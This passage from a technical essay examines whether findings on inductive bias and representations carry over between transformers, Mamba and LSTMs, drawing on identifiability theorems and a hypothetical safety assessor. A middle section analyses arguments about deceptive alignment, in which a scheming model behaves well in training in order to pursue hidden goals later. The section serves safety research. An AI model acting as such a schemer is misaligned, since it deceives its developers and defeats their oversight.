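| Copying long, unpredictable text; answering questions that come after it | memory that grows with the text, as in softmax attention |
| Induction; counting pairs | a way to combine neighbouring tokens, and some memory |
| Steering vectors, the tuned lens | a residual stream |

Linear attention does not meet the requirement in the first row, because it too can compress the past into a state of fixed size. The last row is the least certain, because Mamba and RWKV share other components with transformers, including normalisation. Trying the same tools on LSTMs with and without residual connections would show whether the tools work because of the residual stream.

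## When evidence from one architecture supports a claim about another

Most of the evidence about features and algorithms comes from transformers. Applying a result from architecture A to architecture B takes an argument with four premises:

1. Networks of architecture A have a certain bias, according to a stated measure.
2. We know what causes it.
3. Architecture B has the same cause.
4. Nothing else in B cancels the effect.

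The claim that Mamba has a simplicity bias rests on the components it shares with the MLPs that Teney's group tested. Nobody seems to have measured whether Mamba's gates and state update cancel the effect of those components, so the argument makes the bias likely but doesn't establish it. Even if each of the argument's four premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 66%.

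Earlier results show how inferences from one architecture to another go wrong. Parity is simple by description length but as complex as possible by sensitivity, so the claim that transformers prefer simple functions has no clear meaning for LSTMs until we name the measure. Two other recurrent networks separated numbers by last digit where an LSTM failed, and the LSTM improved once Fu's group gave it residual connections, so recurrence alone does not explain the failure. Mamba shares a residual stream and normalisation with transformers, but its short convolution gave it its own preference between two rules that fitted the same data.

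### Four possible causes of a shared result

When two architectures give the same result, the cause may be the data, the task, a shared component, or the way engineers select designs.

| Cause | What we should observe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Changing the data removes the result, while changing the network does not | peaks at period 10, which raw counts of numbers also have |
| Task | Training on another task removes the result, even with the same data and architecture | masked autoencoders, which differ from other vision models |
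| Shared component | Removing the component removes the result, with the same data and task | residual connections, which helped an LSTM separate last digits |
| Selection | Designs that engineers rejected or never tried lack the result | Teney's Fourier network, which has no preference for low frequencies |

A result can depend on both the training data and the architecture. A transformer stopped separating numbers by their last digit when Fu's group replaced the numbers in its training text with random ones, and a deep LSTM without residual connections failed to separate them even with the original text. An experiment that varies only the data can therefore show that the data matter, but not that they would produce the result in every network.

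Unlike the other three, selection explains why successful networks share components. It gives some reason to expect that a future design will share whatever biases improve scores on today's benchmarks, even if it has new components. It gives no such reason for properties that don't affect those scores. To test for selection, researchers could generate designs at random, train them all, and check whether the result is as common among those that perform badly as among those that perform well.

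Comparing trained models rarely shows why their representations differ. Cárdenas Piepereit chose four transformers from four developers partly to distinguish the effect of attention type from that of training data. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between the three models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones. It was at most 0.11 between these models and FLAN-T5, whose encoder attends in both directions. This suggests that attention type matters more than developer, but the ranges for nearest-neighbour agreement largely overlapped (0.19 to 0.43 among the three models, 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5). FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, which alone could explain its low CKA.

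Two networks can also differ because of noise. In the experiments of Bangachev and colleagues, the noise appeared to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. A difference between a transformer and Mamba that disappears on common words is therefore likely due to noise, while one that remains is likely due to the architecture or the training procedure.

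### Identical outputs imply related representations

The strongest reason to expect shared representations does not depend on architecture at all. It comes from identifiability theory, which asks how much of a model's interior its outputs determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute the probability of each output y for an input x as

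p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, f(x) is the final representation of the text so far, and g(y) is a fixed vector for each token. Any network can compute f, and Roeder and colleagues mention both LSTMs and transformers.

They proved that if two such models have the same probabilities, then f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. The theorem has these conditions:

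- Both models compute their probabilities with the formula above.
- Their representations have the same number of entries, M.
- Their probabilities are exactly equal for every input and output.
- The output vectors are diverse enough. In each model, the differences g(a) − g(b) for some M pairs of outputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs.

Language models have more than enough outputs for the diversity condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 entries in its representation. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't meet the condition, because it has only 1,000 classes and its representation has 2,048 entries.

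The proof is short. If two models have the same probabilities, they also have the same ratio of probabilities for any two outputs a and b. The sum in the formula cancels from each ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

This is one linear equation for the entries of f′(x). M suitable pairs of outputs give M equations, which is enough to solve for f′(x). The coefficients don't depend on x, so the same matrix works for every input.

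For example, suppose two models have two entries and three tokens.

| Token | Output vector in model 1 | Output vector in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| c | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If model 1 represents a text as (3, 1), the scores for a, b and c are 3, 1 and 0. If model 2 represents the same text as (u, v), it gives the same probabilities only when u + v = 3 and v = 1, so its representation must be (2, 1). In general, (p, q) in model 1 corresponds to (p − q, q) in model 2.

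A linear probe that works on one model therefore has a counterpart that works equally well on the other. The theorem doesn't guarantee that individual units match. It also doesn't guarantee high CKA or nearest-neighbour agreement, because A can stretch some directions and shrink others.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and the requirement that both representations have the same number of entries, and reaches a weaker conclusion. In each model, only the part of f(x) in a certain subspace affects the probabilities, and the linear relation holds between those parts. For instance, if representations have three entries and every output vector has a zero in the third position, the third entry of f(x) can take any value without changing the probabilities.

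Marconato and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that a linear probe can separate texts by whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" to "Is the text written in English?"

### Nearly equal outputs guarantee much less

Separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities to outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign almost the same probabilities while their representations are not even roughly linearly related. They measured the difference between the two models' probabilities, p and p′, by KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when the models agree exactly. The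 usual training loss is the KL divergence from the data to the model, plus a constant.

Their construction starts from a model in which each input's representation points towards the output vector of the correct label. To make a second model, they shuffle the output vectors among the labels and move the representations with them, so that each input still points towards its own label. Then they lengthen all the output vectors in both models, which makes the models more confident. For each input, both models give nearly all the probability to the same label, although their labels are arranged differently. In the table, a linear similarity of 1 means that one representation is an exact linear transformation of the other.

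| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence misses the difference because it gives almost no weight to labels to which both models assign very low probabilities, even though those probabilities also help determine the representation. For an image of a cat, the loss is almost the same whether "ship" is a billion times less likely than "truck" or the reverse.

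The evidence that this happens in trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two entries in the final representation. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and a linear similarity of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. Two entries also force the ten classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours, while wider representations leave room for more. The two runs still show that networks with nearly equal test losses can have different representations, even within one architecture.

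A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax, and proved that representations are nearly linearly related when the logits are close enough. They note that the two models need not have the same architecture. They also proved that a small KL divergence implies close logits if no label's probability falls below some τ:

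(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL

This bound is too loose to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000.

Similar prediction errors in a transformer and a Mamba model are poor evidence that their representations match. The two models may not have similar outputs on every kind of text. Jelassi's group found that Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia transformers of the same size, but were far worse at looking up a number in a long list. Their outputs therefore differ on the kind of text where we would expect the architectures to differ.

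The theorems above also concern only the final representation, whereas most research on features examines earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to those. If training fully determines a network's outputs, then an earlier layer is the same in every run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

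ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the model, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is 0.01, the square root is 0.14, and if L is 0.5, it is 1.1. The bound is therefore tight only if the later layers hardly distort distances at all. Nelson and colleagues say that this is difficult to test, though several common training techniques push networks in that direction. How much the later layers distort distances may also depend on their components, so for earlier layers the guarantee is no longer independent of architecture.

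### Deceptive alignment and the simplicity argument

Some AI safety arguments about deceptive alignment, or scheming, rest on claims about inductive bias. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. It can behave identically to an aligned model during training, so the training data can't determine which of the two we get, and the outcome depends on inductive bias.

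In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that training favours a deceptive model over an aligned one. One version of the argument assumes that training reliably finds a simple solution, whatever path it takes. A solution is simple if its algorithm takes few bits to specify in the weights. An aligned model's weights have to specify what its developers want, or at least a reliable way of finding out. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its knowledge of the world that it should do what its developers want for now. The deceptive model's advantage grows as the developers' aims become more complicated.

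Speed counts against the deceptive model, which has to do this extra reasoning each time it runs. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, on the grounds that the smallest networks able to fit their training data tend to generalise badly. But he also concedes in the talk that researchers understand inductive biases poorly, and he leaves open whether the deceptive model's advantage is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

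Hubinger cites work by Mingard's group as evidence that the path training takes matters little. The group found that training and random sampling favour the same functions, but it used small networks, none of them transformers. Related experiments measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a function's outputs, not the number of bits needed to specify an algorithm in the weights. A deceptive strategy could be simple to describe and still be hard for a given architecture to learn, as parity is for transformers.

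Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a related doubt about whether training can turn an ordinary model into a schemer. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. Making a model care about outcomes slightly further in the future may not lead it to scheme, in which case the change brings no benefit. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a path of small improvements that ends in scheming, since high-dimensional spaces often contain routes that nobody would have guessed. Whether such a path exists could depend on the architecture. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers that compute parity are isolated points in weight space, an obstacle that doesn't seem to affect LSTMs.

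"Speed" also needs a definition. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes three measures: the number of steps a program takes on an average input, the number of gates in an equivalent circuit, and the depth of that circuit. A transformer runs every layer for every token, however simple the calculation, so its architecture limits computation but doesn't favor faster algorithms. State-space layers use a similar amount of computation per token but can carry an unfinished calculation from one token to the next. A hybrid might therefore be able to complete a chain of reasoning that is too deep for a transformer to complete without writing out its steps.

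### What should we count?

Carlsmith also discusses a counting argument. Only a few goals make a model aligned, but a great many would give it a reason to scheme, so there are "more" schemers that do well in training. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network generalised. Training can also find bad solutions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't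 infer which kind of solution training will produce by counting the possible solutions of each kind.

In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument, which weights each possibility by its simplicity. The experiments on P(f) help to show why this matters. The vast majority of functions overfit, but simple functions take up much more of the space when we count settings of the weights instead of counting each function once, and a network with a steep enough bias will generalise. The overfitting example therefore refutes only the version of the argument that counts functions equally.

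However, the corrected argument depends on how much of the space of weights leads to each kind of goal, and nobody seems to have measured this in any architecture. The answer could also vary between architectures, since widening the distribution of the weights alone changed which functions dominated in tanh networks. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines a counting argument as holding only when we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. An inductive bias could be such a reason, so we can't settle the question by counting until someone has measured the bias.

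Belrose and Pope also argue that known biases count against scheming. One is the bias towards low-frequency functions, which they think counts against it because a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now succeed.

Whether a simplicity bias discourages a function depends on how simplicity is measured. A function of 20 bits that outputs 1 only if every bit is 1 can stand in for a model that misbehaves on one rare cue. Of the roughly 21 million ways to choose an input and flip one bit, only 40 change the output. The function's average sensitivity is therefore about 2 in a million, compared with 1 in 20 for a function that copies one bit. But if we write the function as a sum of products of bits, every product has the same weight, so the average frequency by Teney's formula is 10, about the same as for a function whose outputs are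 chosen by coin flips. A bias against high frequencies might therefore discourage this function, but a bias towards low average sensitivity would not.

The table sets out what each premise needs.

| Premise | Measure it needs | Closest measurement | Networks measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models are simpler | bits needed to specify an algorithm in the weights | Lempel-Ziv complexity of outputs | small MLPs |
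| Training finds simple solutions by any path | probability of each solution under training and random sampling | the same, for labels of up to 100 items | small MLPs, convolutional networks, an LSTM |
| Deceptive models are slower | steps, gates or depth | none | none |
| Schemers are more numerous | share of weight space for each kind of goal | share of weight space for each seven-bit function | small MLPs |
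| Low-frequency bias discourages scheming | response to rare cues | average sensitivity, Fourier score | small MLPs, LSTMs, transformers |

The second and last rows include measurements on networks trained on real images and text. But the second row includes no transformers, and the real-data measurements in the last row were of average sensitivity, which a rare cue barely affects. None of the five premises has direct support in large transformers, so there is no transformer result yet to apply to other architectures.

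### An assessor facing a hybrid

Suppose a safety assessor has studied a transformer and now has to judge a hybrid trained on the same text, with five Mamba-3 layers for each attention layer. The assessor has probes, steering vectors, a map of the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt, and measurements of recall and sensitivity.

The assessor can start by comparing the two models' outputs, which takes little compute. The comparison should use logits and include long texts, because models with similar average losses can still differ greatly. If the logits are close, the assessor can fit a linear map between the two models' final representations on half of the texts and test it on the rest. If the map works on those texts, probes trained on one model's final layer should also work on the other's once the map is applied.

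The two models' logits are most likely to be close if the developers trained the hybrid to imitate the transformer, in which case the training objective matters. In image experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, training a model to match another model's logits preserved the other model's linearly decodable concepts much better than training it to minimise KL divergence.

Whatever the comparison shows, the assessor should measure these results again:

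- Recall and copying, including on texts longer than those used in training. Lahoti's hybrid beat a transformer on three of four retrieval tests, but on longer texts its success depended on a normalisation step.
- Every circuit that moves information between tokens. The original Mamba stored pairs of words at a different position from transformers, and Mamba-3 lacks the convolution that made this possible. Blocking the attention layers and the state-space layers separately would show which ones the hybrid relies on.
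- Sensitivity, and responses to rare cues in particular. Mamba-3 solves parity and Mamba-2 doesn't, so even results from another state-space model may not apply.
- Probes on earlier layers. The assessor needs to train these again, and then alter the activations they read to check that the hybrid uses the information. Llama-3.1-8B placed the months on a circle that it did not appear to use for calculating.
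- The effect of a fact's position in the prompt, which seems to have different causes in transformers and Mamba.

The assessor can expect some other results to hold and check them less thoroughly. The hybrid probably has most of the transformer's simple features, since Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia. Steering vectors should also work once recomputed from the hybrid's own activations, because the method worked on Mamba and RWKV. But the feature comparison used models with at most 160 million parameters, so applying it to a much larger hybrid also assumes that the result holds at that size.
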